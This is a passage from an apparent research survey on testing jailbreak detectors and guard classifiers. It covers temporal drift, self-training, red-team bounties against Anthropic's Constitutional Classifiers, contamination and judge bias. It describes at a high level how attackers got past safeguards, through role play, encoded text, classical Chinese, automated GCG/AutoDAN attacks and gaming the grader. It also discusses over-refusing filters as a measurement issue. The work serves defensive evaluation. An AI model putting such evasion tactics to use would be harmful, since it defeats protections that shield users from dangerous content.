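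The researchers trained a detector, based on a small Llama model, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate (the share of jailbreaks it missed) rose from 0.2% to 5.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With an average of 390 jailbreaks a month, the detector went from missing about one a month to missing about 21. The true effect of time may be larger, because the Llama model dates from 2024 and its pretraining text could include these public jailbreaks.

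They compared this fixed detector with versions they retrained every week. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at two false positive rates.

| Detector | Period | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | Whole test | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Fixed after the first month | Last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly, human labels | Whole test | 0.2% | 0.3% |
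| Retrained weekly, its own labels | Whole test | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly, its own labels | Last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |

On a million harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% means 1,000. The results at 0.1% are less certain because 0.1% of the harmless queries in this dataset is only about 20 queries.

Over ten training runs, the fixed detector's average detection rate varied by about two percentage points in either direction, so the exact amount of decay is uncertain. The benefit of weekly retraining is clear, since the retrained versions varied by less than 0.1 points. The figures for the last month come from a single run.

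### Why a detector can sometimes label its own data

Surprisingly, human labels made no difference to the weekly retraining. In self-training, the current detector labels each week's prompts, and the researchers add these to the training data as if the labels were correct. This works when attacks change gradually. Suppose a new jailbreak keeps half the wording of an old one. The detector recognises the old half, labels the whole prompt as an attack, and learns the new half in the next round of training. It can then recognise a later version that keeps only the new half.

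This process fails on attacks unlike any the detector has seen, because the detector labels them harmless and is then retrained on those labels. The researchers tested this weakness with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that produce text unlike the human-written jailbreaks in the dataset. Of the attacks that drew a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught only 14% from GCG and 10% from AutoDAN.

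Self-training also needs enough labelled data to start with. With one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, while the fixed detector missed 2.0%. At a 0.3% false positive rate, self-training still cut the miss rate from 4.5% to 2.7%, but retraining every two months instead of every week removed the benefit.

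Retraining on only the hardest examples can also make a detector worse. When the researchers used only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain, it did slightly worse than the fixed detector at a 1% false positive rate. In the malware study, by contrast, people labelled the 1% of new apps about which DREBIN was least certain, and this raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling every app raised it only to 0.82. Uncertain examples are useful when someone labels them correctly, but they are also the ones a detector is most likely to mislabel.

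*JailbreaksOverTime* describes a second system, which finds unfamiliar attacks by looking at what they do. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, each for a different type of harm. If the model's answers cover at least five types, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. It would miss an attack written for one particular request, and it acts only after the model has given a harmful answer. A developer could use it to find new attacks quickly and then train on them, much as Peng and colleagues propose.

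The dataset is biased towards slow drift. It ends in 2023 and covers only single messages with reusable, human-written jailbreaks, and the study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Ordinary users may well change slowly, since *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* found that their attacks don't grow more complex over time. A determined attacker who studies a particular detector could change tactics much faster.

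### New tactics and new harms over time

*JailbreaksOverTime* measures how well detection works as jailbreak tactics change, but not as harms change. The researchers paired nearly every jailbreak with a harmful request drawn at random from one fixed pool, so the harms in December resemble those in February. This keeps changes in the harms from confounding the test of tactics.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a guard that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, they identified six threats that the guard was failing to handle: three tactics, and three harms that it had not been trained to recognise. For each threat in turn, they generated training data and produced an updated guard. The table gives F1 for the original guard, the last version before training on each threat, and the first version after.

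| Threat, in order of training | Type | Original guard | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | Tactic | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| False territorial claims | Harm | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Harm | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | Harm | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role play | Tactic | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
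| Requests in mathematical symbols | Tactic | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Each threat is a held-out test for the versions that came before it. Training on earlier threats raised F1 on later ones by only 3 to 11 points, while training on the threat itself produced the large gains. Frequent updates were therefore much more effective at fixing known failures than at preventing new ones.

The original guard averaged 0.72 on the tactics and 0.45 on the harms, but this is weak evidence that new harms are harder than new tactics. There are only three of each, and Ming and colleagues chose them because the guard was doing badly, so the scores probably understate how well it would handle a typical new threat. The averages also mix different kinds of failure. The guard missed 57% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of harmful role play, but also flagged 67% of harmless role play.

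The harms were also new only to the guard. People asked for help with gambling long before April 2026, but Sangfor hadn't covered it. The result is closer to a category holdout than to evidence about harms that emerge over time.

The study by Ming and colleagues does show that a system built to notice new tactics can miss new harms. They compared their method with AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when prompts look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to the false territorial claims or the physical-harm misinformation, because those prompts looked like ordinary text. Their method instead looks for clusters of prompts whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and people then decide whether a cluster is a new harm or a harmless change in what users discuss.

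A researcher could improve the test by dating the harms as well as the tactics and plotting the results for each separately over time. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the data needed to do this for prompt injection. It includes 32,187 attacks that appeared on real web pages between September 2025 and September 2026, each with a date, an attack type and the attacker's goal. A researcher could train on the attacks from 2025 and test on those from 2026. Every attack comes with a clean copy of the same page, so the harmful and harmless examples would also match in date.

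However, Chen and colleagues began with pages that an existing classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had flagged. The collection excludes attacks that both missed, so it probably has too few of the attacks that were most unfamiliar when they appeared.

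## Independent red teams after training ends

Even the newest attacks in a temporal holdout usually come from people who had never seen the system being tested. A red team that starts work after training ends can study the finished system and choose each new input based on what the system blocks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke or seriously weakened twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They used attacks adapted to each defence, including some from an online competition with over 500 participants.

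Human red teamers also find faults that a fixed list of prompts would miss. In the human test of *Constitutional Classifiers*, one reported attack seemed to bypass the whole system. The cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked, so a fixed test that ran it on stored text would not have revealed the error.

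Tests by human red teams are hard to repeat because a second team would bring different skills and ideas, so fixed tests remain useful for comparing models.

### What makes a red team independent

A red team can be independent of the developer in some ways but not others, so readers of its results should ask six questions.

| Question | Weaker arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target harms? | The developer, from categories it trained on | An outside body, after training ends |
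| Who recruits and pays the testers? | The developer | An outside body with its own budget |
| Who grades the answers? | The developer's own model and scoring rules | Outside experts who don't know which system answered |
| What access do testers have? | A chat window with tight limits | Everything a well-equipped attacker might have, plus a description of the defences |
| Does the system stay frozen? | The developer patches it during the test | Testers attack one version throughout |
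| Do findings return to training before the developer reports the result? | The developer retrains on the attacks, then reports how well the new version resists them | The developer reports first and retrains later |

The choice of harms matters most here. If the developer picks harms from its own training categories, the red team can only test new tactics on familiar harms, which is the top right cell of the harm-by-tactic table.

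Payment affects what testers look for. A bounty that pays only for success gives them a strong reason to break the system, but they will stop at whatever level of success earns the money. A contractor on a fixed fee has less reason to keep trying, and may want the developer to hire them again.

Patching during the test makes the result hard to interpret, because no single version of the system faces the full red-teaming effort. Developers should retrain on what a red team finds, but those attacks then become training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from January 2026, describes a sensible way to reuse them. The researchers built a fixed test of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, all from people whose exchanges had never been used in training. The separation is incomplete, because people in the two groups can still use the same technique.

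### Two systems in one paper

The January 2025 paper on *Constitutional Classifiers* contains two main evaluations, and they concern different systems.

| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | Automated prompts, including 5,681 held-out attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten target queries at half detail | 95% of held-out attempts blocked, against 14% without classifiers |
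| Cost to ordinary users | About 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |

Quoting the strong human result next to the low refusal rate would describe a system that nobody had tested.

### The prototype and its human attackers

Anthropic ran the human test through the company HackerOne as a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

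The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs, which they calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. The estimate may be too high, since people often overstate their hours.

To earn up to $15,000 per report, participants had to get detailed answers to ten fixed queries. A model graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from the answers of a model that had not been trained to refuse. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for that model's answers. Participants had a description of the defences, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. A real attacker would rarely get such reliable feedback, so the participants' failure is stronger evidence for the defences.

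None of the 113 reports passed on all ten queries, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required full detail instead of half, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Only four reports passed on the hardest query, while more than 30 passed on the easiest. The overall result therefore depended a good deal on the hardest queries, and an easier set of ten might have produced a success.

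In the highest-scoring reports, participants mostly exploited the grading by asking vaguer questions or getting very long answers that happened to include many of the listed points. Anthropic argues that such answers would help an attacker less than their scores suggest. That is plausible, but Anthropic designed the grading and reached this view after seeing the results. Exploiting the grading also took up some of the 4,720 hours.

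The test's bigger weakness is the prototype's high refusal rate. Anthropic deliberately made the prototype strict, and a filter that blocks 44% of ordinary traffic will block many attacks too. The test is good evidence that a very strict filter can withstand months of skilled effort, but weak evidence about whether a filter people would be willing to use could do the same.

This red team was independent mainly in that its attackers came from outside Anthropic. Anthropic chose the queries and selected and paid the participants, and HackerOne's staff used Anthropic's model and scoring rules to grade the reports.

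### Does a partial success count?

Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. It reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row. This goal disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, because an attack that worked on only some of the queries would still reveal worrying gaps.

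A simple model in the paper helps to settle when each view is right. It assumes that a process has several steps, all of which must succeed. With a fully detailed answer, a step succeeds 95% of the time, and with a half-detailed answer, 50% of the time. Going by the best participant, the researchers assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The chance of success at each step is then

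*0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77*.

For a process with 50 steps, the classifiers reduce the chance of overall success from 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). But for someone who needs help with only two steps, they reduce it from 90% to 59%. Anthropic's criterion suits complete novices, and Willison's objection is strongest for skilled people who lack a few answers. The model, which Anthropic offers only as an illustration, treats steps as independent and allows no second tries, so it probably exaggerates the protection in long processes.

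### The later system and its held-out attempts

The later system used new classifiers, trained from a written policy about chemical weapons. To test the classifiers, the researchers again chose ten queries in advance and disguised them using published jailbreaks, attacks their own staff had found against prototypes, and text transformations such as translation and ciphers. They dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model that hadn't been trained to refuse, since blocking an attack that doesn't work proves little.

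Some of these disguises also appeared in the classifiers' training data, so the researchers set aside 5,681 attempts that used only techniques and transformations absent from training. This set does test unseen tactics, and the increase from 14% blocked to 95% is large.

All ten queries concern chemical weapons, the subject of the policy that generated the training data, so the harms were not held out. The same ten queries supply the harmful content for all 5,681 attempts, an average of 568 per query, so the test covers far less variety than its size suggests.

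The tactics were also less new to the output classifier than to the input classifier. The input classifier reads the disguised request, while the output classifier reads the model's answer, which may look ordinary whatever the disguise. The output classifiers did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. The researchers give the ordinary look of the answers as one explanation, and add that some held-out disguises made the model's answers worse and therefore more suspicious.

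The researchers chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms on harmless conversations below fixed limits. If that dataset included the held-out subset, as the description suggests, this was tuning on test data. That would inflate the 95% figure, though probably only slightly, because adjusting two thresholds can't teach a classifier to recognise thousands of prompts. Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the figure for 10,000 synthetic prompts and doesn't mention a held-out subset, so it's somewhat unclear how many attempts the figure covers.

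The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 conversations, and it was not statistically significant, according to the announcement. The classifiers' mistaken flags mostly affect chemists. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam-style benchmark and 26% of those in a harder one.

No red teamer had targeted this later system. The paper comes closest to linking the two evaluations in its test of a third set of classifiers, which combined the improved training methods with weapons coverage like the prototype's. The researchers replayed a sample of the bounty participants' prompts against these classifiers. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, and the classifiers refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the prompts had been aimed at a different system, like those written to break earlier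 GPT models, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may not be fully representative.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people, 339, passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out those who tried it and failed.

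For five days, nobody passed all eight questions. Four entrants did over the next two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000. The successful strategies used familiar techniques, such as role play and encoded text, which fits the idea that new attacks often recombine old ones.

In the automated test, no single transformation had got answers to all ten queries, but members of the public found a universal jailbreak within a week. People can combine techniques and adjust an attack that nearly works.

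This test was in some ways more independent than the bounty, because anyone could enter and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But Anthropic still chose the questions and ran the automated grader, which declined to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic later estimated that a better grader would have changed 0.26% of grading results, and regraded the two people who had stopped one question short.

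It also points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. The grader told people at once whether an answer was good enough, and in real use Anthropic could investigate accounts that kept triggering the classifiers. Both points are fair, though skilled attackers can often judge an answer for themselves.

### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports bounties on four systems. The last-generation system is a new version of the design with separate input and output classifiers. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request. The two-stage system screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. The production system replaces the first classifier with a probe on the main model's activations.

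A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight queries.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | Four, at half detail |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | One, at half detail |
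| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None at full detail |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None at half detail |

The last column mixes two standards. Saying that no attack on the two-stage system reached full detail is a weaker claim than saying that none reached half detail.

The production system was attacked for about 1,736 hours, and the researchers call its results the strongest of the four, but the vulnerability counts are too small to establish that. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the last-generation system, 198,000 queries would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-stage system's rate, they would find one or none nearly half the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

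In the bounties for the last two systems, Anthropic gave participants sample queries with their scoring rules, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight queries. The extra help and money should have made participants more likely to succeed, which counts in the production system's favour, but the new queries may have been harder.

The clearest improvement is in usability. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that ran through December 2025, while the original prototype refused 44% of requests. Human red teams got similar results against both systems.

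According to a footnote about the two-stage system, no bounty participant found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight queries, but expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty's failure to find one therefore depended as much on who took part as on the system.

### Tests by outside bodies

Government institutes can recruit and pay their own testers. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The institute uses "universal" for techniques that work across a range of harm categories, whereas Anthropic uses it for techniques that work on most queries within one domain.

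The same report shows that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two leading models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, described a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which is probably the same comparison. When every system eventually fails, time to first success is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. But it varies with the expert, and a comparison of two models can't establish a general trend.

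Davies also reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so the stronger protection evidently hadn't spread to other categories. This doesn't necessarily mean that safety training generalizes badly, because developers often build extra filters only for biological weapons. Still, a developer that quoted only the 5-hour figure would give a misleading impression of its model's safety.

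The UK AI Security Institute also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biosecurity red teaming, which uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The institute helps developers fix what it finds, which is good for safety, but the repaired system then needs a new test with new attacks.

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which measures what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It compares four models under identical conditions, which makes the comparison much fairer than one between separate bounties. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. FAR.AI had also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Such ties are worth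 disclosing, though this one is not evidence of bias. A model that withstood one team's methods and budget may not withstand another's.

Most of these tests used new tactics to elicit harms that developers already guard against. To test protection against held-out harms, an outside body could choose the target harms after the developer freezes the system, and include some that the developer's training policy doesn't mention. The same red teamers should also try to elicit familiar harms, so that the outside body can compare how long the first success takes for each. Judging by the published results, no large red-teaming exercise has done this.

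### What can we conclude when nobody succeeds?

Suppose that *n* independent attackers each have the same chance *p* of breaking a system. The chance that all of them fail is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, so *p ≈ 3/n*.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of *1 − p* is close to *−p* when *p* is small. For the 183 active participants who attacked the prototype, it gives 3/183, or about 1.6%. Even an otherwise ideal test of this size could not rule out that one or two attackers in a hundred would succeed.

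The uncertainty is larger than this, because red teamers are not independent draws from the population of attackers. Anthropic selected them partly for their ethical judgement, so they can't represent people who would use the answers. They also tend to know the same published attacks. If the 183 fell into 18 groups whose members tried much the same things, *n* would be closer to 18 and the bound about 15%.

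Participants' effort also varied. They spent an average of about 26 hours each, but someone could count as active after 15 queries. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the four attacks that got answers to every query from the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A participant who gave up after an hour therefore adds to the sample size but provides little evidence.

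Counting hours instead of people avoids this last problem, but not the others. No success in 4,720 hours gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. The public demonstration produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 4,720 hours would produce no universal jailbreaks about 28% of the time, so the bounty could easily have produced none even if the prototype had been no stronger than the system in the demonstration.

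The bound also applies to a single attacker, whereas a developer has to worry about all of them, since anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.5% chance of finding one, well below the 1.6% bound, the chance that at least one would succeed would be more than 99%.

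## Leaks and scoring errors that survive a clean split

A developer can hold out a category, tactic or source correctly and still publish a misleading result, because the test requests reached the model by another route or the scoring is wrong. Most of these errors make the model look safer than it is.

### Test items in the base model's training data

Holding a category out of safety training does not remove it from the pretraining data. Public safety benchmarks are on the web, sometimes with labels, so a base model's pretraining may have included both the test requests and their correct labels.

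Developers usually check whether a model has trained on test items by searching the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that such a search can miss paraphrases, discussions of the questions and synthetic examples. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for items that set the same task as a test item in different words. They then ran AI companies' filters on the matching pairs, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

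To measure the effect on scores, they trained three models on 10,000 examples each, with and without reworded versions of half the items in a reasoning benchmark. They used four reworded versions of each item, a rate they estimated from real training data. Scores on the other half ended 10 to 11 points higher than with clean training, although part of the gap for one model arose because clean training lowered its score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar average gain, 10.8 points, from the much cruder method of training on three copies of six whole benchmarks. Both results come from reasoning tests, and the effect on a refusal test could be larger or smaller.

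Deleting the duplicated items from the test doesn't fully correct the score, because scores also rose on items with no duplicates in training. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also testing the model on a related benchmark. If scores rise only on the original benchmark, the model has probably learned something specific to it.

Near-duplicates turn up in safety data too. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) trained guard models and, before testing them on outside benchmarks, removed every test item that closely matched any training text. This check removed 313 of 2,000 attacks from WildJailbreak and 43 of 341 from WildGuardTest, even though the training text came from other datasets. It compares strings, so it would miss a fully reworded request. Researchers can find those by using embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to pick out the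 training items closest to each test item, then having a person or model decide whether each pair asks for the same thing.

### A guard that did much worse on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young says training data contamination is a possible cause, but that the study can't prove it.

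The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 (38%) compared with 10 (7%) in the new set. A guard that passes almost everything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when they make up a smaller share of the set. The last two columns of the table remove this effect, using estimates from the published totals that assume each guard was as accurate on the 10 harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

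| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop in points | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |

Llama Guard's drop nearly disappears because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Young presents Granite Guardian's small drop as the best generalization, but that guard caught only about half the harmful prompts in either set. Qwen3Guard's drop is real and far larger than the margin of error, which Young puts at 8.2 points for the new prompts.

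But the new prompts were also harder. Young wrote them for the study, and acknowledges that this may have favoured attacks expected to succeed. Most of the public prompts are open requests for something harmful, while many of the new ones are disguised as academic research or corporate security work. Some of the new ones are arguably harmless, such as "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" In that prompt's category, nearly all the errors were guards allowing prompts that Young had marked for refusal.

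Karne's study suggests that wording alone could produce a drop this large. It took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. The same Qwen3Guard model flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. Nearly half of the blunt versions were new text, and the guard flagged almost all of those too, so new text alone did not defeat it. The underlying requests were still public, so contamination may still have played some role.

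To separate the two explanations, a researcher could write a new prompt to match each public one in harm, tactic and openness, then have people who don't know which prompts are new confirm that both prompts in each pair are equally hard to recognise as harmful. A drop on the new prompts would then be much better evidence of contamination.

### Choosing a model or threshold on the test

Developers train many versions of a model and release one. If they choose it by its score on the held-out category, that score overstates its safety, even though no test prompt entered training. Suppose 20 versions all have a true harmful-response rate of 10%. On a test of 200 prompts, chance alone typically shifts each measured rate by about 2 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 6%. On fresh prompts, that version would score around 10%.

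Readers can't tell from the published figure how many versions developers tested, so developers should report the number. They should also use the training categories, or a second held-out category, to choose between versions, and run the final test once.

Setting a guard's blocking threshold on the test has the same effect. This may have happened on a small scale with the later system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Karne avoided it by setting every guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and then keeping it fixed, so no harmful test prompt could influence it. The choice of harmless prompts still mattered, since the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second collection of harmless prompts.

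Design changes can leak information in less obvious ways. In an earlier version of the study, Karne trained guards on harmless prompts from a different dataset, and one did worse than the untrained guard. In the final version, the harmless training prompts come from WildChat, as do the prompts used to set the threshold. This is a sensible fix, and Karne discloses it, but it means the false positive rate on WildChat is measured on prompts from the same source as those used for training and setting the threshold.

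### Judges that share a model or a rubric with training

A model that both writes the training examples and grades the test may score answers too highly when they resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favour systems trained on data from a related model, whether the judge and generator were the same model, one was derived from the other, or both belonged to the same family. This bias affects which answers a judge prefers, and it may affect verdicts on harm less.

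A shared rubric is probably a bigger problem for held-out harms, because the judge may miss any harm the training policy omits, such as the fake charity appeals in the earlier example.

The error can also determine which of two models looks safer. Suppose each model gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and the judge misses 40 from the model related to it and 10 from the other. The measured rates are 6% and 9%, though both true rates are 10%. To detect this, the researcher can have people label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, then compare the judge's miss rates for related and unrelated models.

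Karne's study needed such a check because Claude Opus 5 rewrote most of the requests, helped to judge whether the rewrites kept the original aim, and labelled the target model's responses. Two human annotators confirmed that the rewrites kept the aim in 97% and 100% of the sets they read. When labelling the responses, they agreed almost perfectly with each other (a kappa of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with the judge (0.60 and 0.63). In most disagreements, the annotators considered an answer harmful help and the judge considered it evasive, so the judge made the target model look safer. The target model was Google's Gemma 4 31B, so a judge can be too lenient even with a model unrelated to it.

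### Dropping test items after seeing the results

Suppose a model fails 16 of 200 test prompts, a rate of 8%. The researcher rereads the failures, decides that 10 of the prompts were ambiguous, and drops them. The failure rate is now 6 in 190, or 3.2%. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but the researcher didn't reread the 184 passes, which probably contain ambiguous prompts too.

Dropping a whole category after poor results can have a larger effect, as with the copyright items that Del Pinal and colleagues excluded. Researchers should write their exclusion rules in advance, have someone who can't see the results apply them to every item, and publish scores with and without the excluded items. Readers can check for exclusions by comparing the item counts in the results and the original benchmark.

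Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, giving a reason for each. The rewriting model refused 29, mostly about biology, and in 24 the direct and blunt versions were too similar. For 7, the model could write nothing more explicit than the original, and the last 7 failed a blind check of their order. None of these reasons depends on whether a guard caught the request, but the study provides little evidence about biological harms. The exclusions have a limited effect on the main figures. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 remaining indirect requests, or 53%. Depending on how it handled the other 67, the share of all 714 would have been between 48% and 57%.

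### Hidden test sets

Keeping the test secret prevents some of these leaks. MLCommons does this with AILuminate, a benchmark of 12 harm categories. Version 1.0 has a secret official set of 12,000 prompts and a practice set of the same size (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

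It also keeps the judge secret. The judge is a group of models, some of them fine-tuned on labelled answers to practice prompts. If developers had the judge, they could use it as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that was still unsafe.

The official prompts are secret, so they are unlikely to be in anyone's pretraining data, and developers can't tune on individual items. But MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from one pool, so the official test is an ordinary random split for a developer who trains on the practice set. In another of Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, training on half of a reasoning benchmark raised accuracy on the unseen half from 66% to 87%. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, although it was close to chance.

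The 12 categories are also public, so developers have had a chance to train on every harm the benchmark tests. If a developer hosts the system under test, it could record the official prompts as they pass through its servers. Outsiders can't check the secret prompts for ambiguity or the judge for bias.

AILuminate grades systems only on the share of responses that break its rules. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a share of 0.1% or less, so a system that refused every request would get it.

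### Matched harmless requests

A model that refuses everything passes every held-out harm test. Everyday harmless requests would identify such a model, but identifying one that refuses anything about chemistry takes harmless chemistry questions. Suppose one model refuses 98% of requests about chemical weapons and 85% of harmless chemistry questions, while another refuses 90% and 4%. The first model scores higher on the harm test, but it has mostly learned to avoid chemistry.

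The harmless requests should therefore come from the same held-out category and resemble the harmful ones in subject, length, wording and framing. A tester can write them by changing only the intent of the harmful requests, as in *HaloGuard 1.0*. A person should then check that each one is harmless.

Karne's training experiments show why wording has to match. The table shows Qwen3Guard's results before and after training on different data. The second column covers new indirect requests that Gemma answered, and the others give the share of harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged.

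| Training data | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless, original wording | Harmless, indirect wording | Harmless, with an alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

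The second guard had partly learned that indirect wording means harm, because every indirect request in its training data was harmful. Writing both harmful and harmless training requests in all three wordings fixed this. If the test had included only ordinary harmless prompts, the second guard would have looked almost perfect. The last column uses questions such as how to kill a computer process, and even the best retrained guard did worse on these than the original.

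Adding borderline harmless prompts to training can cause the opposite error. Karne trained a guard on the harmful requests in their original wording, plus 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. The guard caught only 4% of the harmful indirect requests. OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect, so the guard seems to have learned that indirect wording means a request is safe.

### Requests that the model would refuse anyway

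A guard adds protection only when it blocks a request that the model would have answered. Ordinary recall counts all blocked requests equally, including those the model would have refused by itself. Karne sampled eight responses from Gemma to each version of each request, and counted a version as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

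| Guard | Flagged, all blunt requests | Flagged, indirect requests Gemma refused | Flagged, indirect requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 76% | 63% | 55% |

A developer who tested only blunt requests would rank gpt-oss-safeguard last, yet it caught the most indirect requests that Gemma answered. For the combined system, the share of harmful requests that get an answer is

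*share the model answers × share of those that the guard misses*.

For indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 lowers this share only from 53% to about 50% (0.53 × 0.96), while gpt-oss-safeguard lowers it to about 24%.

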